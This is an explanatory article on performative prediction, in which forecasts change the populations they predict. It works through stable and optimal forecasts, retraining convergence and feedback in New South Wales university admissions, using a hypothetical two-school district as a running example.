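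The district could not tell from its own data that 1.0 is the better forecast. After it publishes 0.6, 60% of families ask for Oak, and on those data a forecast of 1.0 has a risk of 0.40. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into learning, the part that comes from fitting current data, and steering, the part that comes from changing the data. If the district moves from 0.6 to 1.0, its risk on current data rises from 0.24 to 0.40, and steering then lowers the risk by 0.20. The forecast of 1.0 is also not stable, because the best fit to the population it produces is 0.8.

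The optimum is at the end of the range because the response strength is exactly one half. If the share is a + bθ, where b is the response strength, the coefficient of θ² in the performative risk is 1 − 2b, which is zero when b is 0.5. In another town where the share is 0.42 + 0.3θ, the stable forecast is still 0.6, but the optimal one is 0.675. When b is above 0.5, the risk curve bends downwards and its lowest point is always at one end of the range. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the risk can bend downwards even when the loss itself is well behaved and retraining would converge. A method that searches downhill from its starting point could then finish at the wrong end.

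### Sensitivity

How far apart the two predictors can be depends on how strongly the population responds. Perdomo and colleagues measure the response with the Wasserstein-1 distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance between them is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. A distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for any two predictors θ and θ′,

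W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two sets of parameters. Raising the Oak forecast from 0.4 to 0.6 moves 100 of the 1,000 families from Elm, at 0, to Oak, at 1. A tenth of the population moves a distance of 1, so the work is 0.1. The forecast changed by 0.2, so the ratio of work to change in forecast is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. This ratio is the same for any two forecasts, so the sensitivity equals the response strength b.

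Sensitivity can be low even when many people react. If a higher forecast led 100 families to switch to Oak and another 100 to leave it, the distribution of choices would not change and the distance would be zero. A town with equal numbers of trackers and hermits could therefore have a sensitivity of zero.

If ε is zero, the population data never change, and the stable and optimal predictors are both the ordinary best fit. Other populations have no finite sensitivity. In the town where demand for Oak drops from 70% to 30% as soon as the forecast passes one half, a tiny change in the forecast can change the choices of 40% of families. That town has no stable forecast, but its optimal forecast is 0.5, with a risk of 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable predictor exists if the sensitivity is finite, the parameters lie in a closed and bounded range, and the loss is continuous and convex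 (it never curves downwards as the parameters change). Their proof uses Kakutani's theorem, a generalisation of the Brouwer theorem behind the 1954 result.

### How far apart the two predictors can be

The framework's bound on the distance between a stable predictor and an optimal one is

‖θₒ − θₛ‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards, so on a fixed population, moving the parameters a distance d from the best fit adds at least γd²/2 to the risk. The bound is therefore small when people respond weakly and the risk rises steeply away from the best fit.

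The proof looks at how the optimal predictor would do on the stable predictor's population. Let d be the distance between the two predictors.

1. On the population D(θₛ), the stable predictor is the best fit, so the optimal predictor's risk there is higher by at least γd²/2.
2. Moving the optimal predictor from D(θₛ) to its own population D(θₒ) lowers its risk by at most Lεd, because the two populations are at most εd apart and the loss changes by at most L per unit.
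3. On its own population, the optimal predictor must do at least as well as the stable predictor does on D(θₛ). The reduction in step 2 must therefore cover the excess in step 1, which means γd²/2 ≤ Lεd.
4. If d is zero, the bound holds automatically. Otherwise, dividing by d and rearranging gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

For Oak and Elm, ε is 0.5. The loss (y − θ)² has γ = 2. Switching y between 0 and 1 changes the loss by at most 1, so L = 1. The bound is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.5, and the actual distance is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. In the proof, the excess in step 1 is 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16, and the reduction in step 2 is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20.

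The bound holds, but it is of little use to the district because a distance of 0.5 is half the range of possible forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues also derive a bound on the difference in risk, which comes to 1.25 for Oak and Elm. This is no help either, because the risk can never exceed 1. The actual difference is 0.04. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that stable predictors can be far from optimal in performative risk. The result is reassuring only when the sensitivity is small compared with γ/L, and a district would have to measure its families' response to know whether the sensitivity is that small.

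### What the framework assumes

The distribution map depends only on the predictor now in use, so deploying the same predictor in two different years must produce the same population, whatever the district published in between. The map also excludes changes with other causes, such as an ageing population in a hospital's data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls these changes exogenous. D(θ) would not include the rise in New York students' grades between 2021 and 2022 unless a forecast had caused it.

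The framework also assumes that the population has finished responding by the time anyone collects data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that the framework does not specify how long this takes. Traffic may settle within hours of a change in route recommendations, while loan applicants may need years to learn how a new scoring model works. School choice probably involves both speeds, since families can react to a published forecast before the application deadline, but a school's reputation may take several years to change.

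Finally, the map describes the data that the population as a whole produces in response to a model, but not who changed or why. In its general form, it allows people to respond to the model's exact parameters, which they almost never see. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the response depend on the model's predictions instead, so two models with different parameters but identical predictions produce the same response.

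These assumptions make the mathematics manageable, but there is little evidence on how well they hold. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has built a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world and recording the results. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on credit records of 18,357 real people, but they simulated how those people would respond.

### Populations with memory

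Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the response depend on the past. They replace the distribution map with a transition map, Tr(d; θ), which takes last period's population d and the new predictor θ and gives the next population. In one version, a fraction δ of the population responds to the new predictor each period and the rest stays as it was:

Tr(d; θ) = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ).

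Suppose half of Oak and Elm's remaining response arrives each year. Last year the share was 50%, and the district now publishes a forecast of 0.6 every year. The share rises to 55%, then 57.5%, then 58.75%, and approaches 60%. The forecast is right in the long run, so the 5-point gap after the first year reflects the delay in the response and isn't a reason to lower the forecast.

In another version of the model, some groups hear about changes to the predictor later than others. One group responds to this year's predictor, a second responds to last year's, and so on. In a school district, the second group might be families who rely on what an older child's friends were told.

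A population and a predictor now form a stable pair if continued use of the predictor leaves the population unchanged and the predictor is the best fit to that population. For Oak and Elm, the stable pair is a 60% share and a forecast of 0.6. Brown and colleagues prove that stable and optimal pairs are close together under conditions like those of the original bound. But memory can make the population alternate between two states even if the predictor never changes, and it can prevent retraining from settling where it otherwise would.

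Memory can also build up through a predictor's accuracy. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), the population is a mixture of groups whose relative sizes change with the predictor's accuracy for each group. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also mention work by Góis and colleagues (2024) in which people lose trust in inaccurate forecasts and so respond to them differently. That loss of trust would be a problem for the optimal forecast of 1.0 for Oak, which would be 20 points too high every year. Once families noticed, they would probably stop believing it, and the 0.5 in the formula would no longer apply.

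### Several predictors at once

Families may see forecasts from more than one source. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies several predictors whose choices jointly determine the data. Its examples are mapping apps that forecast travel times on the same roads and universities whose applicants tailor their applications to several admissions rules at once. Each predictor i faces a population Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ) that depends on all n predictors.

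Both solution concepts also apply when there are several forecasters. In a performatively stable equilibrium, each predictor is the best fit to the data that all the predictors together produce. In a Nash equilibrium, no forecaster can lower its own performative risk by changing its predictor while the others keep theirs. Forecasters account for their own effect on the data in a Nash equilibrium but ignore it in a stable equilibrium.

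Suppose a local newspaper also forecasts Oak's share and families give the two forecasts equal weight, so that the share is 0.3 + 0.25θ₁ + 0.25θ₂, where θ₁ is the district's forecast and θ₂ is the newspaper's. In the stable equilibrium, both publish 0.6 and both are right, with a risk of 0.24 each. For any given θ₂, the district's risk is lowest at θ₁ = 0.35 + 0.5θ₂. Likewise, the newspaper's risk is lowest at θ₂ = 0.35 + 0.5θ₁. Both conditions hold in the Nash equilibrium, where both publish 0.7, the actual share is 0.65, and each has a risk of 0.23.

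Both forecasters still exaggerate, but much less than a single forecaster would, because each has only half the influence over families. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) defines the optimum for a group as the outcome with the lowest total risk. If the two forecasters coordinated to reach it, each would publish 1.0 and have a risk of 0.20. Narang and colleagues leave open how the two kinds of equilibrium generally compare with the best joint outcome.

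*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability to forecasters who keep updating their models. Suppose each forecaster uses a learning method whose average loss ends up almost as low as that of the best fixed predictor in hindsight. Then a random draw from the combinations of models they have deployed is approximately stable.

### When a forecast changes only the outcome

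*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) narrows the framework to forecasts that alter a person's outcome but not their features. Its example is the early-warning systems that many US school districts use to predict which students may not graduate. A warning can lead the school to give a student extra help, which changes the student's chance of graduating but not their earlier test scores or the other facts behind the prediction.

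In this special case, called outcome performativity, a single function p(x, ŷ) describes the whole response. It gives the probability of the outcome for a person with features x who receives the forecast ŷ. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of graduating if the system predicts success and an 80% chance if it predicts failure, because the school then steps in. A district that knew these two numbers could work out which forecast best served its aims for that student without considering the rest of the population. In the general framework, it would have to compare the entire populations that different predictors produce.

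The original 2020 paper includes an example of this form about a biased coin. To adapt it to a town with two schools, suppose x is 1 for families on Oak's side of town and −1 for families on Elm's side. The predictor gives each family a probability of 0.5 + θx of asking for Oak, and the true probability is 0.5 + 0.1x + 0.25θx. The stable θ is about 0.13, which gives forecasts of about 63% on Oak's side and 37% on Elm's, both correct. The optimal θ is 0.2, which gives forecasts of 70% and 30%, while the actual figures are 65% and 35%. The optimal predictor exaggerates the difference between the two sides, and the exaggeration makes the actual difference larger.

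Kim and Perdomo's restriction excludes any effect of the predictor on who is in the population. It also excludes strategic classification, where people change their features to get a better decision. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out a further condition, locality, which requires that one person's forecast not affect another person's outcome. Even the early-warning example meets this condition only if the school has enough staff to help one student without taking help away from another. Traffic fails it because a driver's travel time depends on the routes the app recommended to everyone else.

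School choice meets the condition only in part. A forecast shown privately to one family might change which school that family lists without affecting anyone else's list. But the family's chance of a seat at an oversubscribed school depends on the forecasts that other families saw, so outcome performativity can describe families' applications better than their offers.

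## Retraining on last year's data

A district that doesn't know how families will respond to its forecast can still publish one, count the applications, and correct the forecast for the following year. Companies and public bodies routinely refit their models to new data, whatever made the data change. Perdomo and colleagues studied an idealised form of this practice, which they call repeated risk minimisation, and proved that it leads to a stable predictor if people respond weakly enough to its predictions.

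### Three towns that retrain every year

Each round of repeated risk minimisation has the same steps:

1. The district deploys the predictor θₜ.
2. Families respond, which produces the population D(θₜ).
3. The district finds the predictor with the lowest risk on that population. This is θₜ₊₁.
4. The district deploys θₜ₊₁ the next year, and families respond again.

In symbols, θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), where G(θ) is the best fit to the population D(θ). A predictor is stable if G(θ) = θ.

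For Oak and Elm, retraining means publishing last year's share as this year's forecast, so G(θ) = m(θ). The district doesn't need to know the formula for m to do this, so retraining is a practical way to look for an accurate forecast.

The table shows three versions of the town. In the original version, the response strength b is 0.5. In the other two, hermits outnumber trackers, so a higher forecast for Oak lowers demand for it, mildly when b is −0.5 and strongly when b is −1.2. If a formula gives a share below 0, the share is set to 0, and if it gives one above 1, the share is set to 1. In all three versions, the only accurate forecast is 0.6.

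| Year | Forecast when m = 0.3 + 0.5θ | Forecast when m = 0.9 − 0.5θ | Forecast when m = 1.32 − 1.2θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.456 |
| 4 | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.773 |
| 5 | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.393 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.120 |
| 12 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 1.000 |

The forecast's distance from 0.6 halves every year whether b is 0.5 or −0.5. With b = 0.5, the forecast stays on the same side of 0.6, but with b = −0.5 it switches sides each year, because a forecast that is too low brings too many families to Oak.

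With b = −1.2, each overshoot is 20% larger than the last until the forecast reaches the end of its range. In year 10, the district forecasts that all 1,000 families will ask for Oak, but only 120 do. In year 11, it forecasts 12%, and all 1,000 ask for Oak. From then on, the forecast is wrong by 88 percentage points every year. If the district had published a forecast of 50% every year instead of retraining, it would have been wrong by only 22 points.

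Even in the original town, retraining leads to the stable forecast of 0.6, not the performatively optimal one. Finding the optimal forecast requires other methods. Kehrenberg and colleagues also point out that until retraining settles, the model in use is never the best one for the population it has produced.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem compares the sensitivity ε with two properties of the loss. Both concern its slope, or how fast the loss rises as the parameters increase.

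- **γ** is the least that the slope changes per unit of change in the parameters. It is the same γ as in the bound on the distance between stable and optimal predictors.
- **β** is the most that the slope can change per unit of change in the data.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable predictor, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After k rounds,

‖θₖ − θₛ‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖.

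Mathematicians call this linear convergence, which means that the distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor in every round.

For the loss (y − θ)², the slope is 2(θ − y). It changes by 2 for each unit change in θ or y, so γ and β are both 2 and the condition is ε < 1. The sensitivity ε is the absolute value of b, so the towns with b = 0.5 and b = −0.5 meet the condition and the town with b = −1.2 does not.

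Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short version of the proof, which shows that retraining brings any two predictors closer together. For two predictors θ and θ′, let d be the distance between their refits, G(θ) and G(θ′). The argument below is for a single parameter.

1. On the population D(θ′), the best fit is G(θ′), so the slope of the risk there is zero.
2. On the population D(θ), the best fit is G(θ). At G(θ′), a distance d away, the slope must be at least γd in size.
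3. Replacing D(θ′) with D(θ) therefore changes the slope at G(θ′) by at least γd. But the two populations are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart, so the slope can change by at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
4. Hence γd ≤ βε‖θ − θ′‖, which gives d ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

If a best fit lies at the end of the permitted range, the slope there need not be zero, but the final inequality still holds. When εβ/γ is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating the step leads to a single fixed point. In the original town, refitting moves forecasts of 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.7, which are half as far apart.

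The speed of convergence matters more to a school district than to a website that can retrain every night. In the original town, a forecast that starts 20 points below the stable one comes within one point of it after five annual refits. If b were 0.9, the theorem would still apply, but the town would need 29 refits.

### At the boundary and beyond

The guarantee ends at ε = γ/β, and Perdomo and colleagues show with an example that it cannot extend further. They use squared loss and an outcome of 1 + εθ, which can take any value. When ε is 1, each refit increases θ by one, so no stable predictor exists. When ε is above 1, a stable predictor exists, but retraining moves further from it with each refit unless it starts there.

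A share of families cannot grow forever, so in a town retraining fails in other ways. If the share is 1.2 − θ, forecasts that start at 0.4 alternate between 0.4 and 0.8 and never get closer to 0.6. If the share is 1.5θ − 0.3, a first forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.45, 0.375, 0.263 and eventually zero, while a first forecast of 0.7 leads to 1. Zero, 0.6 and 1 are all stable in that town, just as calm and a run are both correct forecasts for Merton's bank. Whether Oak ends up with every applicant or none then depends on the district's first forecast.

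Retraining can fail to converge for some loss functions, even when the population responds only weakly to the model. When the loss is a straight line in θ, the best fit is usually at one end of θ's range, and Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which retraining jumps between the ends forever, however weak the response. Retraining can also oscillate when the loss has a sharp corner.

Retraining can also fail to settle when people respond abruptly to a forecast. In the town where demand for Oak drops from 70% to 30% once the forecast passes 50%, retraining alternates between forecasts of 70% and 30%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* notes that decisions based on thresholds often produce abrupt responses like this.

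Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that, when the response is exactly linear, retraining with squared loss converges from every starting point if and only if b lies between −1 and 1. Hardt also shows how to find the stable forecast from three successive forecasts when retraining does not converge, using the fact that the second change divided by the first equals b. For example, if the forecast goes from 0.5 to 0.72 and then to 0.456, the changes are 0.22 and −0.264, so b = −0.264/0.22 = −1.2. The part of demand that does not depend on the forecast is then 0.72 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.32, and the stable forecast is 1.32/(1 + 1.2) = 0.6.

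This shortcut fails if demand also changes for other reasons. Suppose the original town's forecasts go 0.4, 0.5 and then 0.57 instead of 0.55, because of an unrelated, one-off rise of 2 points in demand for Oak. The district would calculate that b is 0.7 and that the stable forecast is about 0.73, which is 13 points too high.

Hardt's other remedy is to add a penalty δθ² to the loss, which divides each refit by 1 + δ. With δ = 1, retraining settles even in the town with b = −1.2, but at a forecast of 0.41, which leads about 82% of families to ask for Oak. The district would need to know b to convert this forecast back to 0.6. In Hardt's basic model, the penalty preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not the absolute numbers. The ranking may be enough for a video site, but a district needs the numbers to hire teachers.

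### Gentler ways to retrain

A more cautious district could move its forecast only part of the way towards the new best fit. Repeated gradient descent does this by taking one step down the slope of the current risk instead of going straight to the lowest point. For Oak and Elm, each step covers a fixed fraction of the gap between last year's forecast and last year's share. In the town with b = −1.2, a district that moves halfway each time forecasts 0.5, 0.61, 0.599 and 0.6001.

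Smaller steps keep forecasts from overshooting the stable point, but not from moving steadily away from it. In the town where the share is 1.5θ − 0.3, a forecast below 0.6 produces a share that is lower still, so even a tiny step moves the next forecast further from 0.6. A general guarantee has to cover both kinds of town. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that gradient steps converge under the same condition as full retraining, ε < γ/β, but more slowly.

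A population that responds slowly can stabilize the shares, just as a cautious district can. Suppose the district publishes last year's share in full, but the population makes only half of its remaining response each year, as in the model by Brown and colleagues. With b = −1.2, the shares again go 0.5, 0.61, 0.599. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes related work by Zrnic and colleagues, who found that learning can become more stable when the model and the population change at different speeds.

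Older data can also help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that refitting each model to data from several earlier rounds converges on a broader class of problems and can be faster than ordinary retraining could ever guarantee. It was also faster on the paper's test problems. If the district with b = −1.2 pools the last two years of applications, its forecasts go 0.5, 0.72, 0.588, 0.535 and 0.646, slowly approaching 0.6. However, pooling also makes the forecasts slower to reflect real changes in families' preferences.

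All these calculations assume data on the whole population. With samples, the modeller must also decide how often to deploy. Under "greedy" deployment, the modeller updates and releases the model after each new data point. Under "lazy" deployment, the modeller collects many data points before each release. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that lazy deployment needs fewer releases but more data. Greedy deployment works best when people respond weakly to the model, and lazy deployment converges faster when they respond strongly. A school district has little choice but to deploy lazily, since it publishes once a year and then receives thousands of applications together.

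The theorem is also weaker when the model is refit on samples, because Perdomo and colleagues then require a sensitivity below half the original limit. The sample size required for their guarantee in each round grows exponentially with the number of facts recorded about each person, so the guarantee is of little use for detailed datasets.

The original theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss can have many dips as the parameters change. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* avoids this problem by placing its conditions on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. Squared error curves upwards as the prediction changes, even when it has many dips as the parameters change. Retraining then converges if the population responds weakly enough to changes in the predictions.

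The original evidence that retraining behaves as the theorem describes came from a simulation in which Perdomo and colleagues trained a lender's model to predict which borrowers would default. Borrowers could, with some effort, change three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines. Each borrower shifted those features by ε times the model's weights, in the direction that made them look safer, but the changes did not make them less likely to default.

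Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed when it was large. Gradient steps also settled for small values, although none of the values was low enough to meet the theorem's condition for them. Retraining can therefore still settle when a theorem's condition is not met, even though the limit for full retraining is exact in the worst case.

### Last year's scores in New South Wales

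University applicants in New South Wales, Australia, have responded to a figure of this kind for many years. More than 20,000 school leavers a year apply through a central clearinghouse, which uses deferred acceptance. Between 2003 and 2016, they could rank up to nine degree programmes. Each programme ranked applicants by a score based mainly on exams, plus up to 10 bonus points that applicants could not predict.

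By law, the clearinghouse showed applicants the previous year's score for each programme. Everyone above that score who wanted a place had got one, even without bonus points. Many students got in below it with a bonus, so the published score was roughly the median among those who enrolled. The clearinghouse told applicants to use it as a guide because the current year's score did not exist yet. In effect, each year's forecast was the previous year's result, as it is when Oak and Elm's district retrains its model.

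Cox, Fonseca and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Preferences in Centralized School Choice Markets*, used these applications to study whether students care how able their classmates will be. They first compared programmes that had published the same score for three years in a row before one published a higher score than the others. They included only applicants who listed fewer than nine programmes, since deferred acceptance gives such applicants no reason to misreport their preferences.

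An extra point on the published score reduced the number of applicants by about 4% on average over that year and the next three. The number of applicants who scored below the programme's earlier published figure fell by about 7%, while the number of higher-scoring applicants barely changed.

The timing suggests that the published figure itself caused the drop. A programme's actual score rose a year before the higher figure appeared on the website, and applications did not change during that year. If the programme had changed in a way that put off weaker students, they would probably have started to avoid it then.

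The second research design follows individual students. Nearly all applicants submitted a list before they knew their own score, to avoid a later fee increase, and could revise it for free after learning their score. Cox and colleagues had both lists for 116,341 students, about half of whom changed theirs. The further a programme's published score was above a student's own, the more likely the student was to move it down the list, but there was no such pattern for programmes with scores below the student's own. In simulations, between 31% and 48% of students would have got a different place if the clearinghouse had used their first list.

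Cox and colleagues conclude that students avoid programmes where they would be near the bottom of the class. Students might dislike ranking low in itself, or they might worry about competition for grades and recommendations. Some may instead have feared rejection. Cox and colleagues argue that this fear would make applications drop suddenly for programmes just above a student's own score, whereas they found a gradual drop. That may not rule out fear of rejection, because unpredictable bonus points also make the risk of rejection rise gradually. The motive makes little difference to the feedback loop, since last year's figure changes this year's applications either way.

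### Do the published scores ever settle?

To analyse the loop, Cox and colleagues define stability for assignments instead of predictors. An assignment is stable if no student, given who the classmates turn out to be, would prefer another programme that has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. In their model, each year's students expect classes to have the same make-up as last year's, and the assignment is stable exactly when this forecast comes true.

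They prove that, for almost any way students might care about their peers, there are markets that never reach this point. In one example, students choose whether to attend a single programme, and most of them dislike being in whichever half of the ability range has more students there. After a year of mostly weak students, strong students attend and weak ones stay away, and the next year the reverse happens. If a fifth of students would attend whoever else came, the average attendee's ability can alternate between the 67th and 33rd percentiles forever.

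Applicants in China call a similar pattern "great and small years". Cox and colleagues cite advice from a 2007 admissions guide to watch for universities where competition is fiercer every other year. Students who follow this advice expect the cycle to continue rather than last year to repeat, so the cycle should weaken if enough students do so.

In New South Wales, the average gap between programmes' published scores and their eventual scores stayed well above zero in every year of the study. Cox and colleagues take this as evidence that the market never reached a stable assignment. But the gap does not show that feedback was pushing the scores apart. If demand for Oak in the original town also moved by a few points every year for unrelated reasons, the forecast would keep missing the actual share, even though retraining was pulling both towards 0.6.

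Their first research design shows no sign of alternating great and small years. After a programme's score rose by one point, it stayed about 0.7 points higher on average over the next four years. If great and small years alternated, the score would have dropped below its old level the following year.

The process only roughly matches the theorem's setting. Each year brings new applicants, who respond mainly to the latest figures, much as a population without memory would. But nobody chooses the published score to minimise a loss, so the condition ε < γ/β has no direct meaning here. A programme's score also depends on what its rivals publish, and nobody has measured how sensitive the whole system is. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict whether these scores should settle, and the fact that they haven't settled isn't evidence against it.

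### The cost of out-of-date scores

Cox and colleagues estimated how many students end up in the wrong programme because the published scores are a year old. Each year's applicants see scores that would have been accurate for the previous year's applicants. The researchers therefore worked out where students with a given score would have gone if they had applied as the next year's students did but faced their own year's admission standards. They compared this with where the students actually went, and used a regression to isolate the part of the difference associated with errors in the published scores.

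The result is between 2.55% and 3.05% of students, depending on what the researchers assume about bonus points. In their preferred version, the 95% confidence interval is 2.48% to 3.62%. They treat the estimate as a minimum, partly because the method misses pairs of students with equal scores who would each do better by swapping places. But they had no record of students' final placements and had to simulate them, so the "at least 3%" in their summary holds only if the simulation and the regression are sound.

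The researchers compare the figure with one from the American system that assigns new doctors to hospitals. The system's operators redesigned it in the late 1990s, mainly because couples wanted jobs near each other, although only about 4% of the doctors belonged to a couple. Low-income and Indigenous students in New South Wales appear to be about 25% more likely than average to be misplaced, but the researchers inferred this from the make-up of each university rather than from individual records.

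Misplaced students may also be less likely to finish. When the estimated share of misplaced students in a university's programmes in one field rose by one standard deviation, the completion rate fell by about 0.06 standard deviations. The p-values range from 0.05 to 0.09 across three versions of the analysis. The effect is small, and the evidence is weak partly because the government publishes completion rates only for broad fields of study.

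### Iterating within one year

Cox and colleagues propose searching for accurate scores before each year's final assignment, instead of waiting many years for the scores to settle. The clearinghouse would divide applicants at random into many small groups. It would show the first group one possible set of classes, collect their lists and run a trial assignment. If the resulting classes differed much from those shown, it would show the next group a different set. Once the resulting classes roughly matched those shown, the clearinghouse would show that set to everyone, collect final lists and assign the places.

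In the town with b = −1.2, the district might tell one group of families that 50% will choose Oak, and find that 72% do. In a group told 55%, 66% choose Oak, and in a group told 60%, 60% do, so the district publishes 60%. The search tries each possibility in turn instead of letting one year's error determine the next forecast, so it finds the stable forecast in a town where annual retraining never would.

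Cox and colleagues prove that the procedure ends in a nearly stable assignment if the list of possibilities is fine enough. Students can gain very little by misreporting their preferences, and with enough groups, almost no student has to submit more than two lists. They describe the procedure as a small change to systems in China, Brazil, Germany and Tunisia that already let applicants revise their lists over several rounds.

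The proof assumes that each small group exactly represents all applicants, which is more realistic for a whole state than for a town. If Oak and Elm's district used groups of 100 families, chance alone would typically move each result by about 5 points, enough to confuse a forecast of 55% with one of 60%. There could also be too many combinations to try, since ten programmes with only ten possible scores each already give ten billion. Cox and colleagues describe a shorter version that shows each group the result from the group before. This is ordinary retraining at a faster pace, and it can cycle in the same way.

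## Why optimising a plan over a fixed predictor fails

Retraining can give Oak and Elm's district an accurate forecast, but Oak still turns away 100 families a year. To match demand to seats, the district has to change something about the schools. It could fit a model to past data, hold the model fixed, and pick the plan with the best predicted result, but this method ignores how people will react once the plan has changed what they expect. Economists once evaluated government policies this way, but by 1982 the method was discredited among academic macroeconomists (Sims, *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*).

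### The naive plan for Oak and Elm

Suppose the district can improve Elm, for example by adding a science programme. Let x be the size of the improvement, from 0 for none to 1 for the largest the district could afford. The improvement directly lowers Oak's share by 0.2x, so

m(θ, x) = 0.3 + 0.5θ − 0.2x.

The district currently publishes the accurate forecast of 0.6. Its planner holds that figure fixed, which turns the formula into 0.6 − 0.2x. The planner wants a share of 0.5, which would give Oak exactly as many applicants as seats. Solving 0.6 − 0.2x = 0.5 gives x = 0.5.

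In the first year the plan works perfectly, and 500 families ask for Oak. The district then publishes that year's share, 0.5, as its new forecast. The lower forecast puts some families off Oak, and only 450 ask for it, so the forecast falls again the year after. The table compares the naive plan with an improvement half the size.

| Year | Forecast if x = 0.5 | Share if x = 0.5 | Forecast if x = 0.25 | Share if x = 0.25 |
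|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.425 | 0.525 | 0.513 |
| 4 | 0.425 | 0.413 | 0.513 | 0.506 |
| Long run | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Under the naive plan, Elm gets 600 applicants for its 500 seats. The district has moved the shortage from one school to the other and paid for twice the improvement it needed.

The long-run effect is the sum of a series:

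1. In the first year, the improvement lowers Oak's share by 0.2x.
2. The next forecast is therefore lower by 0.2x, which lowers the share by a further b × 0.2x.
3. The forecast after that falls by this further amount, which lowers the share by another b² × 0.2x, and so on.
4. The total is 0.2x(1 + b + b² + …), which equals 0.2x/(1 − b) if b is between −1 and 1.

The factor 1/(1 − b) is the multiplier. For Oak and Elm it is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so the long-run effect is 0.4x. An improvement of x = 0.25 is therefore enough to bring the share down from 0.6 to 0.5. The multiplier grows quickly as b approaches 1 and reaches 10 when b is 0.9. Where hermits outnumber trackers, the multiplier is below 1 and the naive plan does too little. With b = −0.5, for example, an improvement of 0.5 would still leave 533 families asking for Oak.

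The smaller improvement leaves Oak 50 seats short in its first year. A district that knew b could avoid the wait by publishing a forecast of 0.5 with the improvement. If families believed the forecast, the share would be 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.5, and the forecast would be right immediately.

The naive planner's model has no statistical error. It correctly puts the direct effect at 0.2x, and its prediction for the first year is exactly right. The district's usual check on its forecasts would not reveal the problem either, because the published forecast becomes more accurate every year as the share moves further from the target. The forecast is 10 points too high in the first year, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third.

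### Three other reasons a plan can disappoint

A plan can also miss its prediction even when families ignore forecasts. One reason is that districts do not choose schools for improvement at random. Suppose a district improves a school only after the school's share of applicants has dropped by 10 points, and the improvement wins those 10 points back. The improved schools then look like schools that never lost applicants, and a model that ignores the earlier drop will estimate that improvements have no effect. Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that whatever led to the decision also affected the outcome.

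Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, discuss a case based on a Pittsburgh study, in which a model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without. This was true, but only because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to admit, they would have sent these patients home. Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting what would happen to each person under each possible decision, instead of what happened under past practice. For a school, this means estimating its applications both with and without the improvement.

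A second problem is that an optimiser also considers plans for which there are no data. Suppose a district has added one or two bus routes to a school, and each brought 20 more applicants. A model that extends this pattern predicts 200 more applicants from ten routes, even if only 60 interested families live too far away to walk. In *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making*, Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2025) warn of the same danger when a shop sets prices, since the price with the highest predicted revenue may be one the shop has never tried.

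The proposed remedy is to consider all the models that fit the past data well, rate each decision by the worst result that any of them predicts, and choose the decision with the best rating. In a simulated pricing problem, this earned over 30% more than the comparison methods. But when demand depended on price in a more complicated way, the most cautious setting did worse than less cautious ones.

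A third problem is that the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Suppose a district considers three sites for a language programme that would really attract 60 extra applicants at any of them, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 20. The planner picks the site with the highest estimate, which is the one whose error happens to be highest. That estimate averages 77, so the district should expect to fall short by 17 applicants, even though none of the three estimates is biased. With 30 such sites, the highest estimate would average about 101.

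James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It weakens as the best option's true advantage over the others grows, but more slowly than they first reported. In one example from their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007), the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart. The planner picks the best option 73% of the time, but the chosen option's true value still falls short of its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average. The original paper reported 0.22.

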